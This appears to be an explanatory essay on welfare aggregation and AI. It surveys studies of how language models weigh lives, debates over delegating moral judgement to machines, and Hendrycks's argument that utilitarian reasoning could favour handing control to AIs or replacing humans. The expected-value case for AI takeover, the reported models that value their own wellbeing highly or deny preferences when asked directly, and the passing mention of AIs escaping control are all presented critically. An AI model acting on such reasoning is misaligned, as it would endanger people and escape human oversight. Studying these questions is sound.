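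Another approach is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Giving x to three of the students and y to the fourth would produce 13 units, more than either answer alone. But this works only when people can receive different answers. They couldn't if x and y were rules for allocating kidneys, because the same rule would have to apply to everyone.

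### Rules that do not reward misreporting

A shared rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and some methods remove that reason. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of an answer, allowing for uncertainty. A rater then gains little by misreporting, as with the median opening hours of the village library. The drawback is also the same, since three raters who mildly prefer x outvote one who strongly prefers y.

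Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she prefers. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report changes the answer only when the rule picks the person who made it. The theorem on misreporting does not exclude this rule, because the rule uses chance. But among the four students, it would leave out the grant three times in four, which is worse for total welfare than tossing a coin. In the worst case, the rule delivers almost none of the available welfare.

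They tested the rule on four sets of choices by real people. In two sets, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and 19 people involved in a food charity chose where donations should go. In the other two, 2,387 people compared AI answers, and visitors to a website decided whom to save in trolley problems. The table gives the share of the best achievable welfare that the random rule lost. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

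| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| AI answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss from using the rule was smallest where people agreed most. It never came close to the worst case, because none of the four groups had a small minority whose very strong preferences opposed the mild preferences of the majority.

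### Maximising welfare within limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person or group. They estimate everyone's preferences separately, cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add them, and measure each person's welfare against what she would get if the AI chose at random. The best outcome that meets every minimum is also the one that maximises a weighted sum of welfare, in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum gets just enough extra weight to reach it.

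Suppose nobody may do worse than under random choice. On the Pell Grant question alone, this forces the AI to toss a coin, since favouring either answer would leave someone worse off than a coin toss would. The rule is less restrictive when it applies to the total over several questions. If the three students each prefer one answer to a second question by 2 units and the fourth does not mind, the AI can give them that answer and still explain the grant. Compared with coin tosses, each of the three loses half a unit on the first question and gains one on the second. This partly meets Nozick's demand that people who lose should get something in return.

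When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the limits to the 2,387 people who had compared AI answers, nobody fell below the minimum. Without the limits, standard training, the random rule and an unrestricted utilitarian sum each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Stricter limits lowered average welfare further, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

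The limits can also reward dishonesty. If one of the three students pretends not to care about the second question, she appears to have no compensation for the first, so the AI has to go back to tossing a coin about the grant. She still gets the answer she wants to the second question, because the other two want it as well. She ends up half a unit better off, but the group as a whole loses 3.5 units.

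All these methods add up the preferences of the raters, who may not be the people affected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* warns that pooling the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reveal society's preferences. In the kidney data, "welfare" means how well the AI's decisions match the raters' views about who should get a transplant. A patient's gain counts only if the raters care about it, so an AI could score perfectly and still give the kidney to the patient who benefits less.

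## How language models weigh lives

A language model could reproduce human biases, because it learned from human writing and people's choices between answers then shaped its replies. This is possible even though it has no children to favour and no money to lose by being generous, which might make it seem more impartial than any person. Researchers test for bias by giving models dilemmas like those psychologists give people and recording which option they choose. In this research, a model's "preferences" are patterns in those choices, whatever causes them. Most of the models tested so far date from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

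### Answering no twice

In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people and also leaned towards answering "no". Their test of omission bias used only 13 pairs of stories. *OMIT the Action*, published by Lee, Song and colleagues in October 2026, used 218 pairs.

The two stories in each pair describe the same situation but reverse what happens if nobody intervenes. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first story, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live answers the reverse. Answering no both times leaves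 the deer alive in the first story and dead in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count answering yes both times as action bias.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
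| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The smallest model in the table did worse than chance, since random answers would favour the same outcome in half the pairs. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the share of double noes was 49 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11 per cent for the 70-billion version. Gemini 2.0 Flash seldom answered no twice but often answered yes twice.

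These figures come from unusually hard cases. To select them, the researchers had a language model answer 657 pairs as each of five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the pairs in which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test answered no twice in 30 per cent of the selected pairs on average, but in about 17 per cent of a random sample from the whole pool.

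Answering "no" twice is also not always a mistake. A driver might refuse to order the deer's death and also think that she has no business stopping a friend who has decided to kill it. A utilitarian would call that inconsistent, but someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would not. The test also can't distinguish a model that leans towards the word "no" from one that avoids acting, because "no" always means doing nothing. Asking half the time whether the driver will let the friend go ahead would separate the two, since "no" would then mean acting.

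Some of the remedies researchers tried made matters worse. Asking models to reason step by step cut double noes from 30 to 14 per cent but raised double yeses from 6 to 14 per cent, so inconsistent answers fell only from 36 to 28 per cent overall. Asking them to state a general moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. When models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, double noes rose to 40 per cent, although a similar exercise had helped people in the motorcycle lawsuit experiment. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that commit to an answer early then rationalise it.

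### Trolleys with nothing at stake

Models are much more likely to act in trolley problems. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems to 14 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told each model to answer as an ethics expert guided by one of ten outlooks, such as utilitarianism, deontology, self-interest or family loyalty. They then compared the 3,780 answers with people's online votes on the same problems.

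In the study, every model diverted the trolley to kill one person instead of five, as 73 per cent of voters did. Every model also diverted it when this would kill whoever pulled the lever, which only 38 per cent of voters would do. To save their best friend, 75 per cent of voters would divert the trolley onto a stranger, but nearly all the models declined.

A model gives up nothing by offering to die in a story, so these answers may be less impartial than they look, though a utilitarian would agree that five lives outweigh one's own. The case is also among the most discussed in moral philosophy, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer. That could explain why models readily choose to act here but often prefer inaction in the less familiar stories about deer and colleagues.

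The models' answers also depended on the outlook researchers assigned them. They stayed closest to the public vote when guided by altruism, fairness or virtue, and moved away from it when guided by family loyalty, the law or self-interest. A short instruction can therefore change how a model weighs lives, and a result under one instruction may not hold under another. Models built to reason before answering were more decisive but did not always agree more with people.

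### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared language models with people who had already faced the same choices. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each of which had to give a single kidney to one of two patients. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that the study was presented at a conference on fairness in computing in June 2026.

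When the patients differed in only one respect, the models usually agreed with most people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They agreed less when the patients differed in how many dependents they had. Most people favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The differences were larger when the models had to weigh one attribute against another. In one experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health.

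Dickerson and colleagues describe this as misalignment with human values, but disagreeing with people is not always a fault. In another set of choices, models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, and people gave more to how long the patient had been waiting. On that point, the models' choices are closer to those a sum of welfare would favour. A rule that always favours one attribute is harder to defend, because it does not weigh that attribute against any other. If the rule always favoured lighter drinkers, it would give the kidney to a light drinker who gains two years over a heavy drinker who gains 20. This resembles the absolute priority that some prioritarians give the worst off, except that the lighter drinker need not be worse off.

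The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In the first experiment, about 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers over 60 repetitions. Part of this difference is expected, since 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than 60 people answering once. But the uniformity would matter if many hospitals used the same model, because a patient whom most people would pass over may have almost no chance of being chosen, whereas she would have some chance if different people decided.

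When the researchers let participants toss a coin instead of choosing, people often did, but most models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference. A utilitarian would not necessarily object to the models' choices, because she needs a coin only when the totals are equal or she cannot tell which is larger. Hosseini told Fetzer that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome, which is not a good reason. Someone who agrees with Diamond that each patient deserves a chance has a better one, but no model in the study acted on it often.

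Training can make models toss coins more often, but mostly not in the cases where people do. The researchers collected 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's choices, and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58 to 77 per cent, about as good as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When tossing a coin was an option, the trained models began to do it too. But more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed.

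### From choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, tries to work out a model's whole scale of value from its choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to reply with "A" or "B".

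They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, because models that were unsure tended to pick the same letter each time. GPT-4o leaned towards A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ, chosen to predict the answers as well as possible:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

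Here Φ converts the gap between the outcomes into a probability, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does in preference training, except that a model makes the choices instead of human raters.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes were ranked in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

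To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that differed in the number of people saved and the group they belonged to. They found that the utility of saving N people from group X roughly followed a logarithmic curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, the number of people from group Y that balances one person from group X is

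e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

On this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. Pirate Wires, an online publication, put the model's value for one Nigerian life at about 20 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

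The exchange rate between two groups depends as much on how a model responds to numbers as on how strongly it favours one group. Suppose a is 0.5 for both groups, b is higher by 1.15 for group X, and every spread is 1. The model then chooses one person from X over one from Y about 79 per cent of the time, and the exchange rate is ten. But it also chooses ten people over one from the same group only 79 per cent of the time. If a were 1, the same preference between the groups would give a rate of about three. A model that responds only weakly to the number of people saved will therefore produce high exchange rates even if it favours one group only moderately.

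The logarithmic curve is a kind of scope insensitivity. The 100th life saved adds only about a tenth as much utility as the 10th. If GPT-4o's choices between gambles followed the curve exactly, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 10 or 1,000, although the coin toss saves 505 on average. For a utilitarian who counts each life equally, utility would rise in a straight line. The result isn't conclusive, because these utilities are inferred from how consistently a model chooses, and a model can consistently choose one option over another even when it values them almost equally.

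GPT-4o also discounted the future much as people do. When Mazeika and colleagues offered it $1,000 now or another sum after one to 60 months, its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Such a curve can reverse a choice as time passes. If a sum t months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1t, then $1,200 in three months is worth about $923, less than $1,000 now. If both payments are two years further off, the first is worth about $294 and the second about $324, so the later one is worth more. Sidgwick's impartial reasoner would not change her mind merely because both benefits had moved further away.

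### Changing the question

One critic used the study's own code to rerun parts of the experiment with slightly different wording. The original question asked GPT-4o to compare, for example, 600 Christians saved from terminal illness with 500 Muslims saved. The new version added that the people in the other group would die, which the researchers had taken the original question to imply. With this change, most of the differences between groups disappeared.

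| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives for one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives for one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives for one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |

The critic argued that a model might treat the original options as two pieces of news. News that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is plainly good, but the same news from the United States is more ambiguous because it suggests that malaria may be spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing an American life any less.

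Mazeika replied that the question was meant to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, but that terminal illness exists everywhere, so learning of one case reveals little about a country. This reply explains the malaria example better than the table. If the news carried no extra information, stating the deaths should not have changed the rates so much. Mazeika and colleagues had also tested other changes of wording, seven languages, typing errors and different labels for the options, and the utilities hardly changed, but none of those tests made the consequences of choosing each option less vague.

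The finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of many people has a similar problem. The questions offered extra years of healthy life to "you". In a smaller test, the same critic found that GPT-4o mini valued those years much less when told that "you" meant an AI assistant. GPT-4o may have given its original answers partly because it was writing as though it were a person.

When other researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently treated lives from different countries as equal. This makes it doubtful that the model has a settled preference that it would act on whenever it could. However, people approve of that answer, and a model could have learned to give it while still favouring some groups when it has to choose. A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option would hide, but it cannot show that the leaning is strong.

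Mazeika also said in this exchange that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgements. He gave no figures, but if he is right, the most alarming rates come from models answering without reasoning first, which nobody would choose for a serious decision. Reasoning does not remove every distortion, though. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, still gave the kidney to the younger patient every time.

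### Later models and loaded words

In late 2025, a writer called Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about a twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people about an eighth as much as black people. Every model favoured women over men to some degree, though Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone equally. In a further piece, Arctotherium (2025) extended the comparison to sexuality.

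These results show that the pattern was not limited to GPT-4o, but they share the weaknesses of the original method. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most among categories of immigrants and ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so no consistent set of welfare weights could produce both rankings. The model seems to respond to the favourable or hostile tone of the words, much as people respond differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost.

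Developers can change such answers through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small version of Llama to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73 to 91 per cent. The assembly consisted of six copies of a larger Llama model, each given a profile drawn from US census data, so the training moved the small model's choices toward the larger model's predictions of what Americans would choose.

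### From answers to actions

These models answered hypothetical questions and made no decisions about real lives. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond forced choices by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the utilities predict more than choices between two lettered options, but it doesn't show how a model would act in a real situation.

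A model can probably tell a questionnaire from a real task, which usually comes with long instructions, documents and a particular goal. If one added sentence can cut an exchange rate from six to below two, a medical record could change it more. Mazeika pointed out in reply that the utilities stayed stable when his team placed the questions inside long records of software work. Those records had nothing to do with saving lives, however. He also pointed out that people would worry about someone who said he hated a nationality, even without evidence that he would hurt anyone. His comparison is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify the claim that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one person from Japan.

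A better test would have a model do a real hospital task, such as ranking a thousand patients by urgency, and then repeat it with only the patients' nationalities changed. If the order stayed the same, the exchange rates would matter little for that use. If it changed, the hospital could count how many patients had moved down the list. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the American hospital algorithm similarly, by examining the scores it gave to real patients.

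## Whether to hand the weighing of welfare to machines

Even if a language model ranked a thousand patients in the same order whatever their nationality, the hospital would still have to decide whether to act on its ranking. The case for doing so, and for letting machines weigh people's welfare more generally, goes roughly like this:

1. People weigh welfare badly, because feeling, framing and self-interest distort their judgement.
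2. A machine can apply one standard to everyone.
3. So a machine's totals will be closer to the truth than people's.
4. Whoever gets the totals most nearly right should make the decision.

Myers and Everett (2025) describe the appeal of AI systems that give moral advice in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Such systems could help anyone at any hour, predict outcomes that people struggle to foresee, and judge consistently because they have no friends or relatives to favour. Some philosophers compare them to an "ideal observer", an imagined judge free of human bias, much like Hare's archangel.

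### Testing the argument

The evidence supports the first premise, although some of the best-known biases have shrunk or vanished in replications. People also judge better with simple help, such as seeing the options side by side or listing the weaknesses in their own case. A hospital should therefore compare the machine with an official who has that help.

The second premise is true of a fixed formula but less clearly true of language models, whose apparent preferences between groups of people can change when the question is reworded slightly. A single standard, such as the liver score's five-year limit, can also be a bad one.

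Even a consistent standard can produce inaccurate totals. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that any reasoner with limited resources must trade breadth, the number of individuals and relationships it tracks, against depth, how far into the future it follows them. A reasoner can save effort by grouping people, but it must then treat everyone in a group alike.

Schemes A and B show how this could go wrong. Together they affect 110 people, who form 5,995 pairs. A machine that tracked every person and every possible relationship would have to update 6,105 items for each year it looked ahead. If it could make only 61,050 updates, it would stop after ten years. By then A has delivered all of its 300 units and B only 200 of its 400, so the machine would choose A. If it treated the hundred and the ten as two groups, it could easily look 20 years ahead and would choose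 B, but it would miss any differences within the groups.

A more powerful machine could track more people for longer. Kanwal and colleagues think developers should aim for that instead of training machines to copy human judgements, which would also copy human limits. This is a good argument for using machines to predict consequences, but Kanwal and colleagues measure improvement against a fixed moral objective without saying what it should be.

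More computing power also may not help a machine notice what matters. The bioethicist Larry Churchill argues in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) that ethics needs emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning. An AI could be excellent at logic and still fail to recognise an ethical problem. A welfare sum omits any harm that nobody recognises, however carefully the machine adds up the rest.

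According to the fourth premise, the right decision is the one with the highest total. A machine that followed it, even with perfect figures, would leave Jones under the equipment in the television station if enough people were watching the match. Scanlon's objection to adding up the viewers' small losses applies equally to a rescuer with no biases. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could still let a machine estimate what each person stands to gain or lose, and let people decide how to combine those estimates. This would keep much of the benefit of delegation, but people would have to check the estimates for hidden judgements, such as how many years of life to count.

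### One error in every hospital

When many institutions use the same machine, they all make the same mistakes. Suppose officials at a hundred hospitals each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of the patients they ought to treat, and a model replacing them all would wrongly refuse 10 per cent. If each patient can apply to only one hospital, the model halves the number of mistakes. But if patients can apply to three, and the officials' mistakes are independent, all three officials will wrongly refuse only 0.8 per cent of these patients. The model will give the same answer each time, so 10 per cent will still go without treatment.

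Officials who share a bias do not make independent mistakes, so the true figure for them would lie between 0.8 and 20 per cent. A mistake in a shared model is also quicker to correct, because one change fixes it at every hospital. But it may take longer to find, because no hospital will get different results that might make someone suspicious.

Another objection is that the machine's welfare weights are hidden and perhaps nobody chose them. But an official's weights are hidden too, sometimes even from her. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which they could never do with an official. So hidden weights are a better reason to test machines before using them than to trust officials instead.

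Patients can rarely run such tests themselves, and Sarah Meredith could not even appeal against her liver score. A patient who disagrees with a doctor can at least ask for her reasons and tell her about facts she has missed, but one who receives only a score has no reasoning to challenge, even if the score is right.

### What people will accept

Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read about moral dilemmas and then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers do not find them all. Utilitarian advisers recommended the killing because it would have better consequences overall, while the others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

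Participants trusted the AI less than the human expert when both gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI. Even when they agreed with the advice, they thought they were less likely to agree with the AI again than with the human. When the victim's death was the means of saving the others, participants trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, less than non-utilitarian ones. When the death was a side effect, 70 per cent of participants favoured the utilitarian option, and participants trusted utilitarian advisers more. But once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, they found less trust in utilitarian advisers in both kinds of case.

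The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about impartial help, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for a charity or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. Only 22 per cent of participants favoured the impartial option in these cases. They again trusted utilitarian advisers less, but this was because they disagreed with the advice. When an adviser recommended killing someone, disagreement did not fully explain the distrust, which was stronger towards humans than towards AIs. Participants expected AIs to be utilitarian. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore be useful for raising options that people avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

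Attitudes can change once people see the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked GPT-4 to answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, in the style of its author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a pilot study, lay people, business students and a panel of clergy and academics compared GPT-4's answers with Appiah's without knowing who had written them. They chose the AI's answer 57 per cent of the time. The panel chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but was too small for this to show a real preference.

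In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five of the dilemmas:

| What participants saw | Participants | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 219 | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 211 | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 212 | 53.7% |

Some of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may be due to a change in the question. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the other two said which answer was more useful. Someone could prefer a human adviser and still find the machine's answer more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, so the 7-point difference between them is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they know it came from an AI.

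In July 2026, Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reported Appiah's explanation of the study's result. He thought the AI was persuasive and had found a "cultural average" in its training data. If he is right, the result is poor evidence that the AI weighs welfare impartially. A machine trained on the writings of a slave-owning society might have given advice that most slave owners found useful.

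People may also distinguish between making moral decisions and enforcing them. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people rated how much they would prefer an AI to a human. The average rating was 46.9 for checking that others kept to moral standards and 34.5 for making moral decisions. Among those asked about enforcement, 35 per cent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, while 52 per cent of those asked about decisions said that each moral situation is unique.

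People's stated trust in an adviser is an unreliable guide to how much the advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian, but still moved their own judgements towards the AI's. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real rewards. A hospital therefore could not rely on its staff's distrust to protect patients from bad advice, or on their approval as evidence that the advice was good.

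### If machines have welfare too

A machine that weighs welfare might one day have welfare of its own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider this possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gains far more from resources than a human does. It resembles Nozick's utility monster but is easier to imagine, because many moderately happy copies of a digital mind could take the place of one impossibly happy creature.

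Shulman and Bostrom argue that total welfare would eventually be much greater in a world populated by super-beneficiaries. They also describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If super-beneficiaries gain 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources, this compromise gives up only about 0.01 per cent of the highest possible total. If civilisation came to command a million times its present resources, humans would have a hundred times what they have now. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would still prefer to give humans nothing.

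In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this reasoning had become dangerous. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), makes roughly this argument:

1. Total utilitarians give everyone's welfare equal weight, whatever their species.
2. AIs may become sentient, and may produce far more happiness than humans from the same energy.
3. Total welfare would then be highest if AIs received all the resources, even if humans died out.
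4. Many influential people at AI companies hold utilitarian views or lean towards them.
5. They need not want humans to die out. They may only be willing to risk it for the sake of a much larger total.

Some invented figures show how the last step could work. Suppose a future under human control is certain to be worth 1 unit, while handing control to AIs has a 10 per cent chance of producing 1,000 units. If that fails, humans die out and nothing of value replaces them. The expected value of handing over control is 100 units, so a utilitarian who had only these two options would accept a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe.

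Hendrycks's critics replied that utilitarians have strong reasons to be cautious. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it had, which might do nothing for anyone's welfare. AIs might also feel nothing, or suffer. And utilitarians can usually wait. If waiting gave up 1 per cent of a possible gain of 1,000 units but raised the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected value would rise from 100 units to 495. This is a good argument against hurrying, but it does not protect humans permanently, because the same calculation could favour replacing them once the risks were low enough.

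Hendrycks's evidence about AI companies is weaker than his argument about the theory. He cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. Much of the essay's other evidence consists of personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Such ties do not show that anyone would risk human extinction, and many effective altruists work to prevent it. Even so, a post on a forum for effective altruists, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, called the essay well informed and urged them to have an answer ready.

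Some people favour giving AIs control. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who would give it to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Hendrycks replies that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. This reply is strong because it does not depend on utilitarianism being false. But it also counts against his own proposal that the US government eventually block utilitarians' influence in AI companies, since officials would then decide which moral theories were acceptable.

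### Weighting by connection

As an alternative to utilitarianism, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes weighting each individual's welfare by their connection to whoever is making the judgement:

value = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here w is an individual's welfare and c is how closely they are connected to the person or AI making the judgement. If a mother's weight for her daughter is 0.5 and her weight for a stranger is 0.1, she will choose 10 units of welfare for her daughter over 40 for the stranger, because the weighted totals are 5 and 4. Hendrycks thinks this matches common sense better than utilitarianism does, and that it lets humans care about AIs without agreeing to be replaced by them.

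*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to how Eigenism divides a fixed amount of concern among copies of a person. If one tortured man has a welfare of −10 and a weight of 1, the total is −10. If a million copies of him are tortured, each has a weight of one in a million, and the total is still −10. By this count, torturing the other 999,999 makes nothing worse. This stops a crowd of copies from outweighing everyone else, but it also ignores nearly all of their suffering.

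Other critics worry that weights based on connection could excuse prejudice, because people feel closer to those of their own race, sex or nationality. Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism. An AI using the formula may also be more closely connected to its own copies than to any human, in which case it would favour them. To prevent this, its developers would have to choose a human and tell the AI to judge from that person's position.

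### Four safeguards

**Fixed rights** set limits that no total can override. A rule that an AI may never deprive people of what they need to live would exclude the gamble with human survival, however happy the AIs might be. It would also protect a single patient from being harmed for the sake of many small gains to others. But following the rule loses welfare whenever breaking it would do more good, and rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a rescue robot that must not let anyone injure a human being. It might stop a bystander from cutting open an injured man's windpipe to help him breathe. Training an AI with limits on harm, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person, is more flexible but depends on accurate estimates of welfare.

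**Weighing several moral theories** protects an AI against relying on a single theory that turns out to be wrong. In the standard method, the AI scores every option under each theory and multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, the probability it gives to the theory being right. It then adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

Szabo and Modgil apply this method to a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either the insulin in the left-hand room, which many diabetics may need, or an unconscious patient in the right-hand room. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in a two-level theory like Hare's. Both theories favour saving the insulin, which scores 2.2 on these credences, against 1.2 for saving the patient.

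But the robot's computer is too weak to predict reliably how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on difficult predictions, then rescale the credences for each room so that they add up to 1. For the left-hand room, both theories depend on such predictions, so rescaling restores their original credences. For the right-hand room, the two-level theory uses a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises.

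| | Credence, left | Score, left | Credence, right | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot now saves the patient, although saving the insulin is the better choice under both theories. Szabo and Modgil accept this result. They compare it to university admissions in which women do better than men in every department but worse overall, because more of them apply to the departments that are hardest to enter. Their view has some merit, because both theories' verdicts rest on the same doubtful forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But it would be simpler to correct the forecast and score the options again under both theories. Giving a theory one credence for the left-hand room and another for the right makes the two sums hard to compare.

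The standard method also gives great influence to theories with enormous stakes. Suppose an AI has a credence of only 1 per cent in total utilitarianism, which scores replacing humans at 1,000,000, and 99 per cent in a theory that scores it at −1,000. The weighted sum is 10,000 − 990, or 9,010, so the AI favours replacement. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, prefer a moral parliament, in which theories have delegates in proportion to their credence. A theory with 1 per cent of the seats could not win a vote just because it assigned higher stakes. But a majority of delegates with a mild preference could outvote a minority for whom the issue was grave.

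**Collective consent** asks the people affected which options they would accept. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better one is available. An AI could then choose the remaining option with the most welfare. Under their basic rule for protecting minorities, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. A group that makes up 30 per cent of the population must prefer more than 70 per cent of the options, so with ten options it can block the two it likes least.

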